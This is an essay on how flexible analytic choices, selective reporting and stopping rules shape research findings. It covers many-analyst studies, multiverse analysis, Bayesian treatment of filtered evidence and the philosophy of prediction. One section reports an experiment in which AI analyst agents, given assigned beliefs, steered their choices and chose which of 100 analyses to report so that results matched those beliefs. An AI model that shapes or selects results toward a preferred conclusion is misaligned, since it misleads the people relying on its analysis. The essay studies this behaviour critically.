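Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment to show how flexible analysis can produce false findings. They reported that 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). A song cannot change when someone was born, so the result was certainly a false positive.

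Simmons and colleagues then disclosed what they had left out. They had tested 34 students, used a third song, and asked ten other questions. They had checked for significance after about every 10 participants, without deciding in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

They also simulated 15,000 samples of random data with no real effect, starting from a design with 20 people in each of two groups. For each choice, they counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave p < 0.05.

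| Choice left open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Outcome: use either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Sample size: add 10 people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Gender: ignore it, adjust for it, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Conditions: run three, then compare any two or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size together | 14.4% |
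| Outcome, sample size and gender together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

No single choice raises the false-positive rate above 13%, and if the four had acted independently, the combined rate would have been about 36%. The actual combined rate is much higher because the options multiply. With three outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways to handle gender and four ways to handle the conditions, a researcher has 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 possible combinations. Even when Simmons and colleagues required p < 0.01, all four choices together gave a false positive 21.5% of the time.

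The 60.7% applies to a researcher who uses every option whenever needed and accepts any significant result. The share of findings in psychology that are false also depends on how often researchers behave this way and how many of their hypotheses are true, so 60.7% is not an estimate of that share.

As a remedy, Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors disclose every measure and condition, and report their results with and without any exclusions and adjustments. They admitted that disclosure within an article would not reveal whole studies that researchers never published.

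The four simulated choices are only a small part of what a researcher decides. Of the 34 choices that Wicherts and colleagues list, two concern the hypothesis, seven the design, four data collection, 15 the analysis and six the report. Many design choices create options for the analysis. A researcher who measures anxiety with both a questionnaire and a heart monitor can later decide which counts as the outcome. Even an experiment with three levels of one treatment offers seven comparisons: all three levels, any two of them, or any two combined against the third.

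Wicherts and colleagues drew up the list by discussion, so it does not show which choices researchers exploit most often or which do the most damage. It also includes practices that few people would call defensible, such as misreporting p-values.

### Many teams with the same data

To find out how much flexible choices change results in practice, rather than in a simulation, organisers of many-analyst studies give many researchers the same data and question. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) recount in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* that the first such study asked whether football referees treat darker-skinned players differently, and produced 29 different statistical models with results from modestly negative to strongly positive. In another, described by Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) in *The replication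 crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the images in the same way, and their conclusions differed.

Breznau and colleagues recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The data came from six questions in an international survey about whether governments should provide things such as jobs, health care and housing, covering 31 countries and up to five survey years between 1985 and 2016. Each team first reproduced an earlier study by Brady and Finnigan, which had found mostly no effect. The teams then designed their own analyses and submitted plans before running them. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a significant result to get published.

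The 71 teams produced 1,253 numerical estimates. A little more than half were not significantly different from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams reached 89 verdicts, because some gave separate verdicts for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

To explain the differences, Breznau and colleagues then identified 107 decisions and characteristics that at least three teams shared. The features of the analyses explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics at most 1.2%. All the measured factors together left 95.2% unexplained. Differences between the analyses, not chance, must still account for all of the variation, because the same code run on the same data should give the same answer. So much was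 unexplained because a fairly simple statistical model of common decisions could not capture how rare decisions, or combinations of decisions, affected the result.

Some of the disagreement may also be less serious than it looks. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) points out that the teams were testing several hypotheses. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for health care, and the number of immigrants in a country is not the same as the number who arrive each year. Engzell adds that most estimates were close to zero, and that much of the variation was between estimates from the same team. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke say that they were reproducing a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than looking for the best test of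 the hypothesis.

Both points are fair. The spread of the 1,253 estimates exaggerates how much the teams disagreed about any one precise question. But researchers often start with a question as loose as this one, and a reader who sees only one team's article will not know how different another team's answer might have been.

### Multiverse analysis

When many analyses are defensible, a researcher can run a multiverse analysis. She lists the decisions she has to make and the reasonable options for each, runs every combination, and reports all the results. She can also present the estimates as a specification curve, which sorts them from lowest to highest and shows which options produced each one. The school district might use three outcomes, keep or drop pupils who changed schools, and adjust or not for last year's scores, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 estimates. If all 12 show a similar gain,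 it hardly matters which one the analyst would have preferred.

The weakness of this method is that someone must decide which versions are reasonable. Suppose the app appears to improve spelling in all four spelling analyses but has no significant effect on the other two outcomes. The success rate is 4 out of 12, or 33%. If the analyst adds three more outcomes that the app does not affect, the rate falls to 4 out of 24, or 17%. If she decides that only spelling is relevant, it rises to 100%. The data and the app are the same each time. The estimates also come from the same pupils, so 12 similar results are not 12 independent confirmations, and every version may share the same flaw.

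One team's list may also leave out choices that other teams would make. When Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 analyses of the immigration data, 23 decisions explained about 16% of the variation in results. The share explained was much lower for the real teams, which suggests that their work differed in ways the simulation did not include.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tried to build a broader list with AI agents, which are language models that write and run their own analysis code. They gave the agents different views on immigration and had them analyse the same survey. After an automated review for serious errors, 4,392 analyses remained, and 71% of these gave negative estimates. Miao and colleagues then defined the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result t₀ is among the results T of all these analyses:

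m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

An m-value is like a p-value, except that it describes how a result would vary with a different analysis of the same data, rather than with new data under the same analysis. If the human teams' results were typical of the agents' results, about 5% of the teams' results would have m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did.

Miao and colleagues consider this and related patterns consistent with substantial selective reporting. But the same excess would appear if people used a wider variety of methods than the agents did, and about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried. The teams also had little reason to report selectively, since they were sure of publication. An m-value still depends on a judgement about which analyses are reasonable, and whoever chooses the agents, their instructions and the reviewers now makes that judgement.

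### Whether preferences explain the choices

Many-analyst studies show that researchers' analytic choices affect results, but not why researchers make those choices. Two teams may choose differently because they trained in different departments, use different software or understand the question differently. To show that preferences explain the choices, a study must find that researchers who want different results choose analyses that favour the results they want.

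Breznau and colleagues asked the researchers about their attitudes to immigration before the analysis began, and found no significant association between those attitudes and the results. Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the 1,253 estimates, which came from 158 researchers in 71 teams, and concluded that the two were associated.

The researchers had said, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether their country's immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half of its members answered 5 or 6. Answers of 1 or 2 were rare, so they generally called a team anti-immigration if at least one member gave such an answer. Two teams met both definitions, and they counted these as pro-immigration (*Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, 2026). This gave 31 pro-immigration, 9 anti-immigration and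 31 moderate teams.

The raw differences were small, with average estimates of 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau interpret an estimate of 0.01 as a one-percentage-point rise in support for social programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. The teams differed more in their significant results. Among estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were significantly negative and 3.7% significantly positive. Among those from pro-immigration teams, 2.8% were significantly negative and 5.9% significantly positive.

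When Borjas and Breznau then adjusted for team size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and academic discipline, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams grew from 0.033 to 0.085 (standard error 0.031, p = 0.008). The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.02 to 0.15, so the true gap could be small or very large even if the statistical model is right.

Borjas and Breznau attribute the conflict with the earlier result to how Breznau and colleagues had analysed the data. The earlier regression compared teams' attitudes while holding their methods constant. If pro-immigration teams prefer to count new arrivals rather than all immigrants, and this produces more positive estimates, then their preference influences the results through the choice of method. A comparison among teams that all counted new arrivals would miss that influence. Borjas and Breznau are right that such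 a regression cannot rule out this kind of bias. But Breznau and colleagues had also correlated attitudes directly with each team's average result, without adjusting for methods, and again found nothing significant. Borjas and Breznau themselves attribute the large gap mainly to the adjustment for discipline.

They also looked for the choices responsible. They picked out five:

- whether the team combined the survey questions into one outcome
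- whether it measured the number of immigrants or new arrivals
- whether its model allowed for differences between countries and years
- whether it used all the available countries
- whether it included the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau averaged the estimates from each combination and found that pro-immigration teams chose combinations with averages 0.058 higher than those anti-immigration teams chose. They conclude that the five choices account for 68% of the gap (0.058 divided by 0.085).

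This figure is partly circular. When only one team used a combination, the combination's expected result is the average of that team's estimates, so the combination appears to explain the result perfectly, whatever the real cause. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. A better test would rerun each combination while holding the rest of the analysis constant.

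### The dispute over the immigration result

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced these numbers but argue that the gap is an artefact. They mainly object to how Borjas and Breznau adjusted for discipline. Borjas and Breznau categorized teams by their members' disciplines and compared teams only within the same category, so a team alone in its category could not affect the estimated gap. Auspurg and Brüderl say this effectively excluded four teams with 80 estimates, all of which contradicted the claim of ideological bias. When they changed the categories to bring these teams back, the gap was no longer significant. It also lost significance when they defined the outcome and weighted the estimates as Breznau and colleagues had done in 2022.

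The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes more of their comment. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models. The effect of ideology was not significant in any of the 81 that avoided the choices they criticised, and was positive and significant only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. Auspurg and Brüderl also object that when an association is near zero until researchers add a control, the model is often badly specified, so the control needs a good theoretical justification.

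In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau say that the claim of a coding error is false and that nothing in the comment requires a correction. They also point out that their article had acknowledged its small sample and other limits. In a version dated 23 June 2026, they add that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile. Borjas and Breznau take this as a sign of bias.

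This last argument has little bearing on the result. Auspurg and Brüderl may choose studies they already suspect, or look harder for weaknesses than for strengths. Either would be a reason to check their work, but whether the four teams affect the estimated gap does not depend on who noticed it.

Borjas and Breznau described their categories openly, and comparing researchers within disciplines is reasonable, since training can influence both politics and methods. Their coding therefore looks more like a researcher degree of freedom than a "coding error." But if a finding disappears when four of the 71 teams are added back to the comparison, it is fragile whether or not anyone made a mistake.

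Borjas and Breznau had tried to rule out such fragility. They ran 883 models, combining the options from their own tables, and found a significant effect of ideology in 88.2% of them, at a threshold of p < 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. They also reported similar results when they controlled only for the lead author's discipline, and when they used 28 categories for every combination of disciplines. Only the first of these checks helps their case, because its broad categories should leave few teams alone in a category, while dividing 71 teams into 28 categories probably leaves more of them alone.

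The two sides built two multiverses from the same data, and ideology was significant in most models of one and almost none of the other. The share of significant models in a multiverse is not the probability that the bias exists. Auspurg and Brüderl's multiverse is more informative on the disputed point because it varies the coding and weighting that they suspected of producing the result.

Their case leaves open the possibility that ideology had some effect. With only nine anti-immigration teams, a modest bias could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The raw averages are in the order that Borjas and Breznau's theory predicts, but the gap of 0.033 may or may not be due to chance. Borjas and Breznau call their analysis exploratory because the original experiment was not designed to test for ideological bias and political views were not randomly assigned.

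It is also not entirely clear which result the researchers wanted. A reader commenting on the blog post points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state, while many academics on the left hope for the opposite. A supporter of immigration would therefore not always welcome a positive estimate. In their supplementary materials, Borjas and Breznau report a correlation of only −0.08 between researchers' attitudes to immigration and their belief that the hypothesis was true. That belief had no significant effect on the results.

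Both sides accept that the teams produced widely different estimates from the same data, so this dispute does not undermine the finding that choices matter. The experiment does not reliably support the claim that political preferences explain those choices.

### Assigning beliefs to AI analysts

Miao and colleagues ran an experiment with AI agents that would be impossible with scientists, whose political convictions can't be randomly assigned. They wrote short descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs and gave one to each agent, along with the same data and the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. They did not tell any agent to reach a particular conclusion. The questions concerned immigration, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. There were 20 agents on each side of each question. Each agent ran ten rounds of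 ten analyses and then chose one of the 100 to report.

On all four questions, the reported results differed in the direction of the assigned beliefs. For immigration, the gap was 0.020. Miao and colleagues describe this as 72% of the gap between human researchers, but their human figure comes from the same disputed data. More tellingly, when they shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship, the gap shrank to 0.008 but remained highly significant, so the agents' choices alone could create a difference.

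The researchers recorded every analysis, so they could see where the difference arose. There was almost no gap in the first round, but it grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when they chose which analysis to report. Agents with the pro-immigration description were more likely to measure new arrivals, which tended to give positive estimates. Two agents also showed asymmetric scrutiny when simple models gave slightly negative estimates. An anti-immigration agent recorded them as evidence that immigration reduces support, while a pro-immigration agent attributed similar estimates to differences between countries and added controls.

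Of the 160 reported analyses, 137 passed an automated review. Human reviewers with doctoral training in statistics or related fields examined 40 analyses, and a majority of reviewers found no major error in 31 of them. But the reviewers often disagreed with one another, so their approval is only a rough guide to quality.

The experiment shows that an assigned belief can steer a series of defensible choices towards a matching result. It does not show how often this happens among human researchers, who have their own careers, colleagues and convictions, whereas a language model may only be playing the part its instructions describe. The experiment also varied the agents' assigned beliefs but not their incentives. Conclusions can differ even without opposing beliefs. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that AI analysts reach systematically different but defensible conclusions from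 identical data, depending on their methodological preferences and which language model they use.

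## What a selected result is worth as evidence

Suppose the school district reports only that a randomised trial of its reading app, with 400 pupils in each group, found a significant gain. How much this should change a reader's mind depends on what the district would have done after a bad result. The reader learns how a trial turned out if the district would have reported a failure just as readily, but only that one trial succeeded if the district would have kept running trials until one did.

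### Filtered evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, explains the problem with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Someone flips the coin ten times and says, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The right conclusion depends on how the speaker chose what to say:

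- If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds are 2³, or 8 to 1, that the coin favours heads.
- If the speaker reports every head and never mentions tails, the other seven flips were tails. The odds are 2³/2⁷, or 1 to 16, so the coin probably favours tails.
- If the speaker had decided to report those flips only when all ten together made a bias towards heads more than 98% probable, there were at least eight heads. The odds are then about 101 to 1.

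The three heads are the same each time, so a listener who considers only the heads cannot get the right answer. The listener has to ask how probable it was that a speaker following this rule would say these words. For a hypothesis H, Bayes' rule becomes

posterior odds = [P(report | H) / P(report | not H)] × prior odds

The fraction is a Bayes factor (also called a likelihood ratio) for the report, including the choice to make it.

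In an earlier essay, *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky describes a more extreme filter. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. The owners bid to hire a "clever arguer". The owner of box B bids more, so the arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with true facts that point to box B. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes first and then estimates a probability. The two may reach similar conclusions, but the inquirer's would have been different if the boxes had looked different. The arguer's conclusion depended only on the bids, so it is evidence about the diamond only if the bids were related to which box contains it.

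The arguments above the bottom line can still be informative. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, points out that many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly, so a good case is some evidence even from a hired arguer. A poor case can count against the claim. In a comment on the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence should rise while the arguer keeps producing points and drop when he stops, because he has run out. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* reaches a similar result with a statistical model, in which a weak supporting point can lower the estimate of a reader who knows the data has been filtered.

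The district's spelling result (p = 0.034) is an example. Suppose it was the best of 20 independent tests, and the app improved every outcome by an amount that each test had an 80% chance of detecting. The chance that the best p-value would be 0.034 or higher is then less than one in a billion. If the app did nothing, the chance would be about 50%. A reader who knows that spelling was the best of 20 should therefore take the result as strong evidence against an improvement of that size in every outcome, although the district presented it as a success.

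Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument merely because someone selected it. People who already know the best evidence for their own side have no reason to assume there is more of it, and the other side's facts are still true. Selection is most dangerous for people who are new to a question and have heard only one side, as is the case for most readers of a research article.

### The best of several attempts

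A reader who knows how many attempts lie behind a success can calculate what it is worth. Suppose the district runs k independent trials of the app, each with new pupils, and says only that at least one found a significant gain. Let α be the false-positive rate of each trial. If the app works, all k trials miss the effect with probability (1 − power)^k. If it does nothing, all k trials correctly find nothing with probability (1 − α)^k. The probability of at least one success is one minus these figures, so

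likelihood ratio = [1 − (1 − power)^k] / [1 − (1 − α)^k]

The table uses a power of 0.8 and an α of 0.05. The last column shows the updated probability that the app works, for a reader who at first gave it a 10% chance.

| Trials (k) | Chance of a success if the app works | Chance if it does nothing | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the app works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 64% |
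| 2 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 9.8 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 33% |
| 10 | nearly 1 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 22% |
| 20 | nearly 1 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 15% |

Extra trials add little to the chance of at least one success for an app that works, because that chance was already 80% in the first trial. They add much more for a useless app. As the number of trials, k, grows, the ratio of these two chances approaches 1, and a reported success becomes almost no evidence that the app works, because a success was likely either way.

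Different analyses of the same data are not independent, but the likelihood ratio for "some analysis was significant" still has an upper limit. Because no probability exceeds 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the false-positive rate of the whole procedure. In a simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who used all four flexible choices had a false-positive rate of 60.7%, so the limit is 1.65. Selected results also tend to exaggerate the size of effects.

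Readers usually don't know k, so they have to average the top and bottom of the fraction separately over the values they consider possible. Suppose a reader thinks the district is equally likely to have run one trial or 20, whether or not the app works. The top is (0.80 + 1.00)/2 = 0.90 and the bottom is (0.05 + 0.64)/2 ≈ 0.35, so the ratio is 2.6. Averaging the two ratios, 16 and 1.6, would give 8.8, which is far too high because most of the false successes that reach readers come from districts that ran 20 trials. Even a 10% chance that the district ran 20 trials reduces the ratio from 16 to 7.5.

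If the district discloses every trial, the reader can count the failures too. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.05 = 16, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.95 ≈ 0.21. One success in five trials gives

16 × 0.21⁴ ≈ 0.03

or about 32 to 1 against the app. A reader who knew only that at least one of the five had succeeded would have calculated 4.4 to 1 in its favour. Two successes in five give 2.4 to 1 in favour, and three give about 180 to 1. Disclosure can therefore help an app as well as hurt it. A district with four successes in five would have every reason to mention all of them, so a district that mentions one and says nothing about the rest invites suspicion.

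These odds compare no effect with an effect that each trial had an 80% chance of detecting. If the true effect is so small that each trial had only a 20% chance of detecting it, one success in five favours the app by 2 to 1. Full disclosure lets readers make both comparisons. It also lets them take either side in the long-standing statistical dispute over whether the rule for ending data collection still matters once they have all the data.

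### Several hypotheses, one attempt each

In the best-of-k formula, every attempt tests the same claim. The district's 20 outcomes test different claims, because the app could improve spelling without improving vocabulary. Suppose the outcomes are independent and the district picks its headline at random from the significant ones. A real effect on spelling makes a significant spelling result 16 times as likely. The other outcomes reduce the chance that a significant spelling result becomes the headline, but by the same proportion whether or not the effect is real, so the likelihood ratio for an effect on spelling is still 16.

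A hypothesis found by searching should start with lower prior odds. If each outcome had a 1% chance of improving, the result raises the odds that spelling improved from 1:99 to 16:99, a probability of 14%. A researcher who had singled out spelling because of good earlier trials might have started at even odds and ended at 94%. Readers make a mistake when they give a hypothesis found by searching the same prior odds as one that somebody had good reason to propose. HARKing encourages this mistake by supporting the selected outcome with reasons that nobody had found convincing beforehand.

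Rubin (2025) defends a similar separation in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*. Rubin argues that when a researcher draws a conclusion about one null hypothesis from one test, tests of other hypotheses do not change that conclusion's error rate, because they have no logical connection with it. This is reasonable for a claim about spelling alone, but not for a claim that the app works, since a gain in any of the 20 outcomes would have seemed to support that claim.

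### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have disputed since at least the nineteenth century whether a hypothesis gains support from having been stated before the data. It may seem to, if a hypothesis found by searching deserves less confidence. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018).

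Dellsén's *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (2025) gives the definitions that most philosophers now use. A hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without such design, even if the data were already known. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, but philosophers often count it as a successful prediction because Einstein seems not to have used it to build the theory.

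Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, illustrate the stakes with a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts that the same evidence will appear. If prediction and accommodation support a theory equally, her lie is irrelevant to her theory. But most people feel that she has claimed more support than she has.

An extreme view holds that accommodated data give no support at all. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued for it roughly as follows:

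1. If a researcher uses facts to build a hypothesis, the hypothesis is certain to fit them.
2. Facts that were certain to fit a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it.
3. Facts that had no chance of refuting a hypothesis do not support it.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, answers with a simple case. A teacher averages a class's test scores and states the hypothesis that the class average is that number. The method would have produced a matching hypothesis whatever the scores were, so the first premise is true. But the method would not have produced this hypothesis if the hypothesis were false. The scores therefore support it as strongly as data can, even though the teacher built it from them. Colin Howson makes the same point about someone who draws many tickets from an urn and estimates the share of black ones from the draws. Fitting a hypothesis to data can thus be good practice,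 and anyone who prefers prediction must explain what goes wrong when it isn't.

Patrick Maher's explanation is that prediction reveals a reliable method. In his thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, one person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and adds that the next flip will be heads. Another person names all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both now say the same thing about the last flip, but the second person seems far more credible. Maher's argument has three steps:

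1. Someone who merely guesses gets 99 flips right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable way of predicting flips.
2. The first person would have recited the right results with or without such a method, so the recital is no evidence of one.
3. A reliable method makes the prediction about flip 100 more likely to be true.

The first step depends on how the reader came to hear of the successful predictor. Eric Barnes imagines a community of coin-flip predictors so large that someone would get a perfect record by luck, as someone wins a lottery. No real community is large enough for anyone to be likely to guess 99 flips in a row by luck, but about one person in a thousand will guess ten in a row. A reader who hears only about that person sees the best of about a thousand attempts.

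Marc Lange raises a different difficulty with a case in which the 99 results alternate strictly between tails and heads. Here the person who watched them is about as credible on flip 100 as the person who predicted them. Lange concludes that prediction mattered in the original case because it suggested that an apparently random sequence followed a pattern, whereas the alternating pattern is obvious without a prediction.

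Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. If her theory fits a result she did not design it to fit, the fit is evidence that her way of choosing theories is well aimed at the truth, whereas a fit she designed is explained by the design and is not evidence of her aim. White believes that the undesigned fit would still be better evidence for a reader who knew everything the scientific community knew, because nobody can see directly how reliable scientific judgement and instruments are.

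Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the problem to noise. Real measurements contain random error. A curve that passes through every point overfits the data, meaning that it fits the error as well as the pattern, and so it will predict new points badly. Douglas and Magnus describe Paul Churchland's example of a neural network that learns to tell rocks from mines by sonar. If the network has too much internal structure, it can in effect memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones.

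A result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike shows how to allow for this. Under certain assumptions, an unbiased estimate of how well a model will predict new data is

log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters

When the score uses natural logarithms, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it makes the observed data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Hitchcock and Sober imagine Penny, who builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, and Annie, who builds hers on all of it. If a reader can calculate both theories' scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. If the reader does not know the theories or how the two women built them, Penny's success is a reason to think she did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, Annie's method, is faulty only when nothing guards against overfitting.

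Douglas and Magnus doubt that a formula can fully replace prediction. Someone still has to decide whether Akaike's assumptions hold and which curves belong to the same family. A theorist could make a complicated curve look simple by fixing all but one of its parameters in advance and counting only the remaining one. Successfully predicting new data gives some assurance that these decisions were sound.

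### The view that only the logical relation matters

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". A hypothesis that someone proposes before seeing the data is usually more credible because there are other reasons to believe it. A guess made without such reasons is no more credible for having come before the data. On this view, the support that data give a hypothesis depends only on the content of the data and the hypothesis and on background knowledge, not on how or when either came about.

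Howson turned this into a calculation, which the district's trial can illustrate. One theory is that the app drills letter patterns and so improves spelling. The rival theory is that the app gives children confidence and so improves one unspecified outcome of the 20. Each theory starts with a probability of 10%. After the trial, supporters of the rival theory fill in "spelling". If they had no reason to favour any outcome, this version started with a probability of 0.5%, a twentieth of the rival's 10%. The spelling result fits both theories equally well, so the letter-pattern theory remains 20 times as probable as the completed rival. The whole difference comes from the prior probabilities, although it looks like a reward for predicting the result.

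Dellsén adds that it would be mysterious if the origin of a hypothesis mattered in itself, since standard accounts of justification do not treat origin as relevant. The argument is persuasive as long as the reader has all the data and can judge the prior probabilities. It is less helpful to a reader who sees one result and does not know what else the researcher tried.

### Severe tests

According to Mayo, data support a claim only if it has passed a severe test, one it would probably not have passed, or not so well, if it were false. Rubin explains that a single planned test with a 5% false-positive rate gives a severity of at least 0.95. If a researcher runs three such tests and reports the only significant one, the minimum severity drops to 0.86. With 20 tests, it would be 0.36.

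In these examples, the minimum severity is one minus the denominator of the best-of-k fraction. It leaves out the numerator, which is the chance of success when the claim is true. Someone who announced an effect whenever a 20-sided die showed a 20 would also have a false-positive rate of 5%. Mayo rules out such cases by treating a low error rate as necessary but not sufficient and requiring it to be relevant to the claim. Severity also leaves out prior odds, so an implausible claim can pass a severe test and still be more likely false than true.

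The requirement separates good from bad ways of using data twice. The class average passes easily. A study of infant care fails because it compared many features, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, and so many comparisons were likely to produce some high correlations by chance. Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo defines severity differently in these two cases, and Mayo replies that both definitions belong to one conception. She does ask different questions, though. For the class average, she asks whether this particular claim could fit the data if it were false, and for infant care, she asks how often the search would find some claim that fits.

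A harder case is the 1919 eclipse, when two British expeditions tested Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight. One set of photographs seemed to contradict him, and astronomers discarded it because they judged that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. Mayo considers this legitimate because the evidence severely tested the claim that the mirror was faulty. Robert Hudson disputes the strength of that evidence. Even if Mayo is right about the mirror, the astronomers may have examined it more closely than they would have if its photographs had agreed with Einstein.

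The same uncertainty affects ordinary data analysis. Rubin discusses an example from Mayo and David Cox in which a researcher plans to relate two quantities directly but switches to their logarithms. Her p-value needs correction if she switches because the logarithms give a smaller p-value, but not if she switches because they lie closer to a straight line. Rubin asks what happens when the logarithms do both. Severity then depends on what she would have done if the better-fitting analysis had given a larger p-value. Critics complain, less precisely, that it depends on her private intentions. Readers can seldom find out either one.

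Karl Popper's measure of severity avoids the problem because it leaves selection out. It divides the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by the probability of the evidence given background knowledge alone. Rubin argues that secret p-hacking doesn't change this ratio, and that Popper relied on other scientists, with different biases, to criticise the result. Such criticism can expose a weak theory, but critics cannot account for failed tests they have never heard of.

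### Timing as a sign of selection

Most philosophers who favour prediction now take a middle position, called weak predictivism. They hold that prediction has no value in itself but is a sign of something else that does, such as a reliable method or a theory without overfitting. Applied to research findings, this means that timing matters only for what it reveals about how the researcher selected the hypothesis and the result. If a reader knew the whole selection process, timing would add nothing:

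P(H | data, selection process, timing) = P(H | data, selection process)

Without that knowledge, timing can matter a lot. Suppose that 90% of results announced as tests of an earlier prediction come from a single attempt and 10% from 20 attempts, while for other results the shares are reversed. With the same power and α as before, a success has a likelihood ratio of 7.5 in the first group and 1.7 in the second. These shares are invented, but they show how the date of a prediction can affect the value of a result solely by indicating how many attempts were likely made.

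The middle position explains why the class average needs no advance prediction, since the method leaves nothing to select. It also explains why the scientist who faked her prediction deceived people about her evidence, since she misled them about the selection process. White's archer is a possible exception to this position, because White thinks prediction would still help a fully informed reader. It would help by showing how reliable the theorist is, which even that reader doesn't fully know, so prediction would still work as a sign.

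John Worrall goes further in separating logic from history. He asks whether a theorist needed the data to build the theory, not whether she happened to use them. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, so someone has to measure it from the bands of light and dark that appear when the light passes through two slits. Those bands support the theory with that wavelength added only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. A further result that follows without any adjustment supports the wave theory itself. This test works best for theories with a clear core and few adjustable parts. In most of psychology and education, readers cannot tell as easily which parts of a claim came from the data, so they have more reason to rely on whether the claim came before the data.

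Dellsén argues that forming a hypothesis to fit data already collected, known as accommodation, has an advantage over prediction. Researchers who have committed themselves to a prediction have a motive to fabricate or distort data, whereas those who form a hypothesis afterwards can fit it to whatever they find. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and over 40 French scientists reported seeing its effects, although it did not exist. Dellsén accepts that prediction has advantages of its own and claims only that accommodation has this one. The advantage shrinks when researchers want a certain kind of result before they have a precise hypothesis. The district's analyst may not have predicted a gain in spelling, but she wanted a gain in something, which gave her a motive to treat losses differently from gains.

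A dated prediction is also weaker evidence than it seems when readers do not see the researcher's other predictions. A researcher could file 20 predictions before a trial and later mention only the one that came true. She would have made that prediction honestly and in advance, but readers who did not know about the others would overrate her judgement.

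## Stopping rules

A stopping rule determines when data collection ends. Optional stopping means looking at the results so far to decide whether to gather more data. A researcher who collects data until p falls below 0.05 makes repeated attempts at a significant result, but each attempt reuses all the earlier data, so the best-of-k formula does not apply.

According to Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, laboratory researchers often privately guess how large a sample they need, find that the result is not quite significant, and run a few more experiments at a time until p reaches 0.05 or they give up. Colleagues were surprised when Ludbrook criticised them for this. Some of them may have stopped because they liked the answer, but there are also good reasons to look at the data early. A medical trial should end if the treatment is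 clearly helping or harming patients, and researchers who were unsure how large a sample they needed can waste a lot of work by sticking to a bad estimate.

### How repeated looks raise the false-positive rate

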